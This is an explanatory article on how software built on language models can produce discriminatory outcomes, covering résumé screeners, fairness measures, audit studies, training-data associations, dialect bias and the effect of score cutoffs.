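# Discriminatory outputs in software built on language models, and why fairness has to be checked continually

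## What counts as an unfair output, and how the software is built

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. Companies, hospitals, banks and public bodies build software on these models to screen job applicants, draft medical and credit assessments and answer questions from the public. An output of this software is discriminatory when it leaves people worse off because of a trait such as race, sex, age or disability, or when it follows from a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. The subject draws on anti-discrimination law, statistics and software testing, which sometimes use different words for the same thing. The model, the software around it, its users and the legal standard all change, so last year's test result may no longer apply.

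Hiring supplies many of the clearest cases. Many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners, according to Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose AI screening software virtually all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims of bias against Black applicants, women and older workers, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

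### A résumé screener and its parts

In an invented example, a distribution company advertises for a warehouse shift supervisor and receives 350 applications, 200 from men and 150 from women. For each application, the company's recruiting software combines some instructions, the job advert, a few company documents it has looked up, and the application into one long text. It sends this text to a language model, which returns a score from 0 to 100. Applications that score 70 or more go to a recruiter, and the rest are rejected.

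Two organisations share control of this arrangement. The provider is the company that trains the model and serves it, usually over the internet. The deployer, here the distribution company, uses the model in its own software.

| Part | In the screener | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns the assembled text into an answer | The provider; the deployer only chooses which model to use |
| Instructions | "Rate this applicant's fit for the role from 0 to 100" | The deployer |
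| Retrieved documents | A guide to supervisors' skills, profiles of three past supervisors | The deployer |
| Score | The number in the model's answer | Neither alone: it depends on the model and on everything in the text |
| Cutoff | 70 | The deployer |
| Human reviewer | A recruiter who reads the applications at or above the cutoff | The deployer |

In practice, the employer often buys the finished screener from a third company and may then control little beyond the advert and the cutoff. The invented version is otherwise close to what researchers test. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a real job posting and a candidate profile, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to call the candidate. They also turned off the randomness in how a model normally picks its words, which a deployer can often do too.

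The provider builds the model in two stages. In pre-training, the first and longest, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. The training procedure repeatedly hides what comes next, compares the model's guess with the real continuation, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next guess is a little better. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, using sample answers, people's ratings of its answers, or rewards for getting a task right. Both stages normally end before the distribution company sends its first application, and sending applications does not by itself change the model. The company usually cannot inspect the training text. The model produces the score "64" the same way it produces any other text, and nobody has calibrated that number against how supervisors perform.

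### Harms, and the legal ideas behind them

The most obvious harm is an unequal decision, such as when the screener turns down women more often than men, or turns down an application because of the name at the top. Software can also serve some users worse without deciding anything about them. If the company adds a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, and it misreads questions in non-standard English, the people who asked them get worse advice and may miss a deadline. A third harm is demeaning or stereotyped content, such as a summary for the recruiter that describes a mother of two as probably inflexible about shifts. Each harm needs different evidence. Unequal decisions can be detected by comparing rates and scores, and worse service by comparing errors per group, but a single stereotyped summary can be objectionable without any comparison. The harms can also overlap, since a recruiter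 who reads that summary may well reject the applicant.

A protected characteristic is a trait on which law or policy forbids unequal treatment. In US employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, sex, colour, religion and national origin, and other statutes add traits such as age. A proxy is information that is not itself protected but reveals or correlates with a protected characteristic, such as a name or a postcode. Because of proxies, software can still discriminate after the protected field is deleted. In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) give the example of Amazon's delivery software, which in 2016 excluded some neighbourhoods with African American communities from a free-delivery service although it made no explicit use of customers' ethnicity. Proxies are harder to remove from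 a résumé than from a delivery database because a résumé is free text. A mention of a women's football team, a historically Black college or a graduation year can reveal the applicant's sex, race or age.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a practice that appears neutral but disadvantages a protected group more than others. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes an example of each, from cases brought in 2019 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The agency alleged disparate treatment by a retail chain because staff at two shops had told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. It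 alleged disparate impact by a trucking company because every applicant had to take the same physical ability test, which disadvantaged women.

If the screener scores the same application lower under a Black-sounding name, that is disparate treatment. If its instructions include a rule to mark down gaps in employment, and more women than men have such gaps, the effect is disparate impact, even though the rule is the same for everyone.

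An unequal effect is not automatically wrong. Ramadan and colleagues point out that a licensing authority may refuse blind people a driving test. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires, and an unbroken career seems a weak measure of how well someone runs a warehouse shift. Disparate impact is the more disputed of the two ideas, and the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called the EEOC's current reading of it unconstitutional.

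### Measuring a difference between groups

Demographic parity is the simplest group measure. It asks for equal rates of favourable decisions, whatever the reasons behind them. Write D = 1 for a favourable decision and G for a person's group. Demographic parity then holds between groups a and b when

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

where P(D = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that gets the favourable decision. In the screener, the share of women who score 70 or more would have to equal the share of men who do.

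Exact equality almost never occurs, so people usually report how far apart the rates are. The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose 100 of the 200 men (50%) and 54 of the 150 women (36%) reach the cutoff. The ratio is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so the screener fails the test.

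The ratio is easy to compute, but people can read too much into it. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups, where chance alone can move the rates substantially, and misses real differences in large ones. A low ratio may also reflect a relevant difference between the applicants, such as more years of warehouse experience among the men. A perfect ratio can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the two biases cancel out in the totals. For example, the screener might add points for women who list team sports and deduct points from women who list children. Individual women would still have grounds for complaint even though the overall rates matched.

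Counterfactual fairness applies to individuals instead. People who test language models use the term to mean that the output stays the same when only the protected characteristic in the input changes. For example, an application should get the same score whether the name on it is Greg or Lakisha. Ramadan and colleagues call much the same condition individual fairness. The literature on causation uses counterfactual fairness in a more demanding sense, based on what would have happened if the person had always belonged to the other group, including any effects on their schooling and career. A screener that marks down employment gaps can fully meet the testers' definition and still select far fewer women than men. The fairness measures assess different things, and some of them conflict outright.

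### The paired test and its human baseline

A paired test checks counterfactual fairness directly. The tester gives the system two inputs that are identical except for a cue to group membership, most often a name, and compares the outputs.

The method comes from field experiments on human employers. Ordinary labour statistics cannot show whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record, and those things could explain any gap in outcomes. Some researchers sent matched pairs of actors to interviews, but no two actors are alike, and the actors knew what the study was for. Written applications, which British researchers were using by 1970, avoid both problems.

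The best-known American version is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They altered real résumés from job sites and sent nearly 5,000 of them in reply to more than 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each résumé a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, or a Black-sounding one, such as Lakisha Washington. They chose the first names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that many people did not associate with the expected race. Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with Black-sounding names had to send about 15, a selection-rate ratio of about 0.67. A better résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more than those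 with Black-sounding names.

Because the names were assigned at random, only the names can explain that gap. But employers might infer social class from a name as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callback rates for individual names with the education of mothers who gave their children those names, and found little relationship.

Kline and colleagues ran the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications to about 11,000 entry-level jobs at 108 large US companies, usually in four pairs per job, with one Black-sounding and one white-sounding name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points for the same experiment, which is what remains after allowing for employer and occupation.

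These results also show how much the choice of measure matters. The gap in percentage points is similar in the two experiments, at about 3.2 points in the earlier one. But employers in the later experiment contacted 24% of applicants, nearly three times the earlier rate, so a similar gap makes a much smaller proportional difference. The ratio in the later experiment is 0.92, which comfortably passes the four-fifths rule even though the evidence that names changed employers' decisions is overwhelming.

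Discrimination also varied between companies. Men and women were equally likely to hear back across the whole experiment, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The fifth of companies that discriminated most against Black-named applicants accounted for nearly half of the contacts those applicants lost. Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between companies, because the gaps varied little with which outside firm ran the hiring website. So the figures are a reasonable human baseline to compare software against, at least for first contact about entry-level jobs.

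Software can be tested more strictly than a human employer can. A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice, so the field experiments varied the other details at random and relied on large samples to average out the differences. A language model normally handles each request independently, so a tester can send it the same application under the names Emily and Lakisha thousands of times at little cost.

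### From a disparity to its cause

An employer that wants its screener to pass such a test has to make that a requirement, and software engineers sort requirements into two kinds. A functional requirement is something the software must do, such as return a whole number from 0 to 100 and forward every application that scores 70 or more. A non-functional requirement is how well the software must do it, such as how quickly, securely or reliably. Engineers usually class fairness as non-functional, because it is not a single function and no single output can establish it. A score of 64 for Lakisha Washington looks fine until someone sees that Emily Walsh got 73 for the same application. The screener can therefore meet every functional requirement and still discriminate. The distinction is not sharp, since "remove the name before sending the application to the model" is a functional requirement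 that serves fairness.

When a fairness test fails, the cause may be the model and the text it learned from, but other parts of the software can produce the same disparity. The profiles of past supervisors might all describe men, or the instructions might call for an unbroken career. The cutoff also matters. If 80% of the men and 72% of the women score at least 60, lowering the cutoff from 70 to 60 raises the selection-rate ratio from 0.72 to 0.90, with the same model and scores.

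Software can also be unfair because it was built to predict the wrong thing. Ramadan and colleagues cite a program that many US hospitals used to find patients in need of extra care. It used health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need, and so rated Black patients as less ill than equally sick white patients. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. Ramadan and colleagues also describe a bank in which one program assesses the risk of money laundering, lawfully using nationality and place of birth, and passes its risk score to another program that sets credit limits. Nationality then influences the credit limit even though nobody chose to include it in that decision.

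Anyone who blames the model for an unfair output has to show that the model caused it. A paired test shows that changing the name changed the output, but not which part of the software caused this. To find that out, the tester has to change one part at a time, first swapping the model while keeping the instructions, then rewriting the instructions while keeping the model. Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias depends on which model an employer uses, when its provider trained it and how the employer words the instructions. Their experiment compared fourteen models under one fixed set of instructions, so it gives good evidence about the models but did not test the effect of the wording.

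## How patterns in training text become a model's preferences

During pre-training, a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. Training reduces the average penalty over billions or trillions of tokens.

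Suppose that passages like "The nurse put down the chart because" continue with "she" nine times for every time they continue with "he". If those are the only two options, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.33 per passage, when the model gives "she" a probability of 0.9. An even split would give an average penalty of 0.69. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in the text. It does this equally for grammar, geography and stereotypes, because the penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

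The model then applies the pattern to people who never appeared in the text. If "supervisor" mostly occurs near men's names, a model that scores applications for a warehouse supervisor may rely on that association for every applicant.

### Counting which words go together

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a standard measure of how strongly two words go together. For words u and v,

PMI(u, v) = log2 [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

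where P(u) is the share of sentences that contain u, and P(u, v) is the share that contain both. The bottom of the fraction is how often the words would meet by chance.

In an invented collection of 1,000,000 sentences, "nurse" appears in 2,000, "she" in 200,000, and both in 1,000. By chance, both words would appear in 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.2 = 400 sentences, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log2(1,000 / 400) = log2(2.5), or about 1.32. If "he" appears in 300,000 sentences, 300 of them with "nurse", chance predicts 600 and the PMI is log2(0.5) = −1. The difference between the two scores, 2.32, measures how much more strongly the text associates "nurse" with "she" than with "he".

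PMI doesn't measure what sentences mean, so a sentence that objects to a stereotype counts the same as one that repeats it or one that simply reports that most nurses are women. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*. They sampled over 3 million English documents from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that is a common source of training text. One program picked out sentences in which a word such as "Asian" describes people rather than something else, such as cuisine. Another classified each sentence's description of the group as positive, neutral or negative.

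Word counts alone linked "Arab" mostly with words like "Palestinian" and "Lebanese", which are not stereotypes. When the score also took tone into account, the negative associations included "terrorist" and "bomb", and the positive ones included "generosity" and "hospitality". Among racial and ethnic groups, white people had the highest share of negative descriptions, over 20%, often alongside words such as "supremacist". The amount of hostile text is therefore a poor guide to which group a model will disfavour. The tone classifier was also trained on another language model's judgements, so any bias in that model would carry over into the counts.

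### When the preferences appear

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. Nearly all came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of models whose developers publish their checkpoints and training text.

The two main benchmarks researchers use, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, consist of matched sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". Researchers compute the probability the model gives each sentence, adjust for length, and count how often the stereotyped sentence scores higher. A result of 50% means the model favors neither kind of sentence overall. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs on topics including race, gender, religion, age and disability. StereoSet has 2,106 examples on race, profession, gender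 and religion.

The table follows the CrowS-Pairs score of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

| Point in training | Stereotyped sentence preferred |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% |
| 0.5% of pre-training | 54.9% |
| 6.8% of pre-training | 58.1% |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% |
| After post-training | 59.7% |

Most of the rise in bias came within the first 6.82% of pre-training, when the model's general language ability was also improving rapidly. Yahia and colleagues suggest that bias and language ability rise together because both depend on learning which words occur near each other. Across the checkpoints, the bias score on CrowS-Pairs and a measure of language ability correlated at about 0.9. This is weak evidence by itself, since any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate.

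A change in a model's score during training is better evidence of learned stereotypes than the score's distance from 50%, because 50% is not a reliable neutral point. On the religion pairs, the untrained OLMo model scored 21% and an untrained Pythia model scored 27%, although neither had learned anything about people. Presumably the wording or length of those sentences tilts the result. By the end of pre-training, the OLMo model's religion score had doubled to 43%, which would still count as leaning against stereotypes if 50% were neutral.

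Scores for individual categories changed even though the total stayed steady. Between the end of pre-training and the end of post-training, the OLMo model's score for race fell from 59% to 56%, while its score for nationality rose from 53% to 58%.

To link these preferences to the training text, Yahia and colleagues computed a difference in PMI for each example. For the sentence about Italy, they compared how often "Italy" occurs within 40 words of "lazy" and within 40 words of "diligent", allowing for how common each word is. They took the counts from large samples of each model family's training text. They then ranked the examples by this difference and by the model's preference, and correlated the two rankings, controlling for word frequency and sentence length (a partial Spearman correlation). Untrained models showed no correlation. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive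 on both benchmarks and in both families, and in OLMo 2 1B it then stayed fairly level through post-training.

This fits the account of next-word prediction but does not prove it. Nobody varied how often "Italy" occurs near "lazy" and retrained the model to see whether its preference changed. Some phrases are also more natural English, which would make them more common in the text and lead the model to assign them higher probability. The models are small, at 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the benchmarks are all in English.

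A third benchmark, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about people, such as which of two had failed classes at school. The smaller OLMo models had bias scores near zero on BBQ, although they showed clear bias on the sentence pairs. They strongly favoured particular answer letters whatever the question, which may have hidden the bias.

### Why deleting a source is no simple cure

If the associations come from the text, removing the worst of it is an obvious remedy, but testing that remedy requires knowing how much the results vary when the text stays the same. Yahia and colleagues examined ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting values and the order in which it reads the text. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, and scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 46% to 65%. The physical appearance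 category has only 72 pairs, so the gap between the extremes is 14 pairs, but two models with the same training text can still differ noticeably on one kind of bias. A developer could not simply pick the best seed, because the model closest to neutral on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet.

They then compared 25 models with about a billion parameters each, which had the same design and training budget but different data recipes (choices of sources, filters and proportions). Dolma 1.7 in the table below is an open collection that mixes web pages with Reddit posts, computer code and other material. Falcon+CC and DCLM-Baseline consist of web pages.

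| Change to the recipe | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Reddit from Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% to 56.3% | 61.0% to 60.4% |
| Remove FLAN, a set of worked instructions, from Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% to 55.3% | 61.0% to 61.4% |
| Keep only the top-rated 10% of Falcon+CC | 56.1% to 59.8% | 61.7% to 63.7% |
| Keep only the top-rated 10% of DCLM-Baseline | 59.2% to 57.3% | 61.9% to 62.9% |
| Keep only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline rated most educational | 59.2% to 52.0% | 61.9% to 60.0% |

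Removing Reddit barely changed the overall scores. It moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but the race scores in opposite directions. Removing FLAN lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for physical appearance. Because every model was trained on the same amount of text, removing one source also increased the share of the others, which contain associations of their own.

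The quality filter that kept the top 10% of documents raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one collection and lowered it by 1.9 in the other. It raised the StereoSet score in both. But each score has a margin of error of more than 2 points either way, each recipe produced only one model, and a change of 3.7 points is no larger than the spread between the ten seeds. The only change in the table that clearly stands out came from the strict educational filter, which cut the CrowS-Pairs score by about 7 points but changed the StereoSet score by only 2. A developer who deletes a source or tightens a filter therefore has to measure each kind of bias again, on more than one benchmark. Udagawa and colleagues tried a more targeted approach, removing some of the negative sentences about each group, but did not train a model on the result.

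### Groups that are scarce in the text

A model can also work worse for a group because its training text contains little of that group's writing. African American English, a dialect spoken by many African Americans, has its own consistent grammatical rules. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues that puts it at as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections. The lower figure is 70 documents in a million. With so few examples, a model can handle the dialect badly while its average penalty barely increases.

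Providers filter raw web pages to remove spam, abuse and poor writing, which makes the shortage worse. Deas and colleagues found that such filters remove African American English disproportionately. One likely reason is that language software has often mistaken the dialect for hate speech or incorrect English, as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) points out. As a result, a filter can delete writing by members of a group it was meant to protect.

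A shortage of African American English in training text is a plausible reason why models write the dialect poorly. Speakers use "be" for things that happen regularly, as in "I be tired after work". *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama 3 model used this form only 14% as often as people do. Models also shift towards standard English when the user writes in the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested which continuations of real tweets models preferred. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room", and all six tended to prefer standard English across the full set of tweets.

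### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training comes after all this and could in principle undo it. To see whether it does, Yahia and colleagues looked inside three small models, OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, before and after post-training. They used activation patching, which works in three passes:

1. In the clean pass, the model reads both versions of a sentence, and the researchers record its internal state at every word and layer. They also record its preference, the difference in average log probability between the stereotyped version and the opposite one.
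2. In the corrupted pass, they add random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy" or "girl", so that the model can no longer read it properly. The preference usually shrinks.
3. In the patched pass, they keep the noise but put back one recorded state from the clean pass, and measure how much of the lost preference returns.

The share that returns is the normalised indirect effect:

NIE = (restored preference − corrupted preference) / (clean preference − corrupted preference)

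For gender, OLMo 2 1B before post-training had a preference of 0.241 on clean input and 0.145 on corrupted input. Restoring the group word's state at the first layer recovered 70% of the difference. In all three models, mostly the same places mattered before and after post-training.

In the more telling test, the researchers took a recorded state from the model before post-training and put it into the model after post-training, then did the reverse. The swapped states worked almost as well as the model's own. At the group word in the first layer, the NIE differed by at most 0.024. This is less surprising because post-training had changed these models very little. The typical similarity between a model's internal numbers before and after was at least 0.987, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction.

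The strength of the preferences shifted a little. Stereotypes about professions grew 14% stronger in OLMo and 10% stronger in Qwen. They weakened by 9% in Llama, and stereotypes about race weakened by 2% to 4% in all three models, but these decreases are all within the margin of error.

OLMo 2 1B kept 60% of its preference for the stereotyped sentence even when noise corrupted the gendered word. This may be because the noise doesn't hide the word completely, but part of what the benchmark counts as stereotyping could also be just a preference for the more common phrase.

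Yahia and colleagues found that ordinary post-training left the sentence preferences of small models largely intact, and they conclude that effective repair has to happen during pre-training. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they did not test post-training designed to remove those preferences. They also measured preferences by the probability a model assigns to a sentence, and these can differ a lot from the preferences in its answers to questions.

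Post-training can add a further disadvantage. Many providers use a reward model, a second model that learns from people's ratings to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The main model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matching texts in African American English and mainstream English. The reward models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on average for the African American English texts, and often scored those texts lower. They also favoured replies in mainstream English to users who had written in African American English. A model can therefore learn to avoid the dialect from reward model scores as well as from its training text.

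### Rejecting a stereotype and still using it

Post-training has a much more visible effect on models' answers to direct questions. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, and it did very well. For example, when BBQ questions gave too little information to answer, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

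They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with groups. A model has no meaningful reaction time, so Bai and colleagues gave it a list of words and told it to write one of two group labels after each. The score is

bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

The score is 1 if every pairing follows the stereotype, about 0 if the pairings are random, and −1 if every pairing goes against it. In one run, GPT-4 sorted fourteen school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to girls were humanities, and five of the seven it gave to boys were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1.

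Bai and colleagues tested eight models with 33,600 different prompts and found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Larger models generally showed more.

Word lists are very different from hiring, so Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make small decisions. For instance, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Ben and Julia, then chose who should lead a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend lower-status jobs for candidates with Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names than for candidates with white-sounding names. Most of the bias disappeared when the researchers asked about one person at a time. For example, GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science, and 100% of the time that they should study humanities.

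GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions. When the association score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. But Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions closely mirrored the word lists. GPT-4 also did both tasks in a single prompt, so it could use its first answer when giving the second, and some of the link could come from the model staying consistent with itself.

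The models favoured gay candidates, so not every result ran against the disadvantaged group. Post-training may have overcorrected an earlier bias against gay people. Some hiring tests have similarly found gaps that reversed from one generation of models to the next.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Later work with similar tests has had mixed results. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the word test to medical topics and found an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 trials. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45, and a much smaller Qwen model scored 0.22. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) also adapted a psychological test and found that models differ in whether they show biased associations.

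*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces implicit social bias in language models to word statistics. Much simpler programs, which represent a word only by the words that appear near it, show the same associations as people do on the Implicit Association Test. Letting a model reason before it answers reduces the bias in some cases but not all.

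### Dialect as a trace of history

Experiments on dialect show the sharpest contrast between what a model says about a group and how it treats the group's members. Hofmann and colleagues adapted an experiment from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities a model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. The results were broadly the same with a second set of tweets, in which the texts in the two dialects did not match in meaning.

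The adjectives came from surveys of American students about racial stereotypes, which began in 1933 and have been repeated several times since. Hofmann and colleagues compared the models' associations with the results of each survey. Across twelve models, the adjectives linked to the dialect matched the 1933 survey most closely and were even more negative overall than those in the survey. When the researchers asked the same models directly about African Americans, the answers were closest to the 2012 survey. The top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive for African Americans, such as "brilliant", but all negative for people who wrote in the dialect.

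The associations also affected decisions. The models matched dialect speakers to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. A general bias against non-standard writing does not explain the results well, since neither Appalachian English nor text with random errors produced the same pattern.

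Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human ratings, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For dialect speakers it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ratings. *Aligning to What?* (2025) comes closer because it applied preference training directly to Llama 3 and Mistral models, and their hidden dialect bias also stayed largely unchanged.

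Hofmann and colleagues attribute the split to the kinds of racism developers look for. Developers know the web contains open racism, so they filter it out and train models not to repeat it. Few look for contempt for a way of speaking, such as parodies of Black speech, which the web also contains. The usual sets of human ratings include no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects alike. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

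Their newest model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment on three newer models, using 15 sentence pairs. The table shows how often each model chose "lazy" as one of three adjectives for the writer, and how often it chose "janitor" over "software engineer" as the writer's job.

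| Model | "Lazy", standard English | "Lazy", dialect | "Janitor", standard English | "Janitor", dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Llama 3.2 | 10 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 3 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Fifteen pairs are too few for precise estimates, and some are poorly matched. One "standard" sentence, for example, contains "ain't". The prompts also forced a choice that a sensible reader would decline to make. Still, the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 is large and shows that the problem had not disappeared from commercial models by early 2026.

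The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of matching tweets, either separately or together. The bias was larger when the model saw both tweets at once, consistent with what Bai and colleagues found for choices between two people. Naming the dialect in the prompt also increased the bias, although Hofmann and colleagues had found that models gave their most favourable answers when the prompt named the group.

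## How software turns a model's preference into unequal treatment

A model's preference for one name or dialect affects an applicant only through the software that acts on the model's answer. In the warehouse screener, an application passes through several steps before a recruiter reads it. Each step can create, enlarge or remove a disparity.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose Lakisha Washington applies for the supervisor's job. Her application contains cues such as her name, her school and the way she writes, and the software can add more. A recruiting site that stores user profiles may attach her name and age to every application she sends, and a postcode lookup can add facts about her neighbours.

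*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test of nine open models in which the prose of anonymised résumés still revealed demographic identity. It also cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues to the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' answers. Screening software that treats the names Emily and Lakisha alike may therefore still give lower scores to text written in African American English. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that models are less accurate when patients describe an illness in their own words, even though the text states neither race nor income.

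The company's instructions then set the task and the form of the answer, which might be a rating of one applicant, a yes or no, or a ranking of several applicants. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) compared all three formats on hiring, lending and medical triage (sorting patients by urgency), using 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In the rankings, candidates at the top of the list the model was given gained 0.11 places on average. That was about twice the largest effect of race on the rankings, although the margins of error overlap. If the screener lists candidates alphabetically, this preference could favour groups whose surnames tend to start with early letters. Shuffling the list would prevent this.

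Other facts in the text can reduce the effect of a model's preference. Young and Matthews first gave four models descriptions of patients in pain that included the patient's own rating out of 10. Two models copied that rating every time, and the others copied it in 83% and 61% of their answers, so the patient's race made almost no difference. But a model that copies a number also copies any bias in it. If Lakisha's application includes an unfair rating from a former manager, the model may repeat it.

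The model then writes a score, and it may use only a few of the available values. Without the patients' own ratings, the same four models used only two to four different pain ratings across all their answers. With so few values, rounding usually removes the effect of a slight preference, but occasionally the preference moves someone's score a whole step.

A cutoff turns a model's score into a decision. If the model gives the same application 64 under the name Lakisha and 73 under the name Emily, a cutoff of 70 rejects Lakisha and passes Emily. If the scores are 75 and 84, both pass and the nine-point difference has no immediate effect.

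The recruiter reads only the applications that pass, so she can reject someone the model overrated but can't reconsider someone it wrongly screened out. If the software shows her the scores, the difference between 75 and 84 may also influence her.

### The same bias under different cutoffs

Where the cutoff sits also determines how large a disparity looks. Suppose two groups' scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, but the means differ by 0.2 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 15 points, that is a difference of 3 points out of 100. Let c be the cutoff, measured in standard deviations above the lower group's mean. Then

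share of lower group passing = 1 − Φ(c)

share of higher group passing = 1 − Φ(c − 0.2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. To pass 10% of the lower group, c has to be 1.28. The higher group's cutoff is then 1.08 standard deviations above its own mean, and 14.0% of that group passes.

| Lower group passing | Higher group passing | Gap in percentage points | Selection-rate ratio |
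|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 14.0% | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| 29% | 36.2% | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 85.1% | 5.1 | 0.94 |

If a model's bias puts one group's average score 0.2 standard deviations below another's, a product that selects roughly the top tenth of applicants fails the four-fifths rule, while one that accepts about half passes. Few people score above a very high cutoff, so a small shift in a group's scores changes the number who pass by a large proportion. With this bias, the ratio of the groups' pass rates falls below 0.8 whenever less than about 29% of the lower-scoring group passes.

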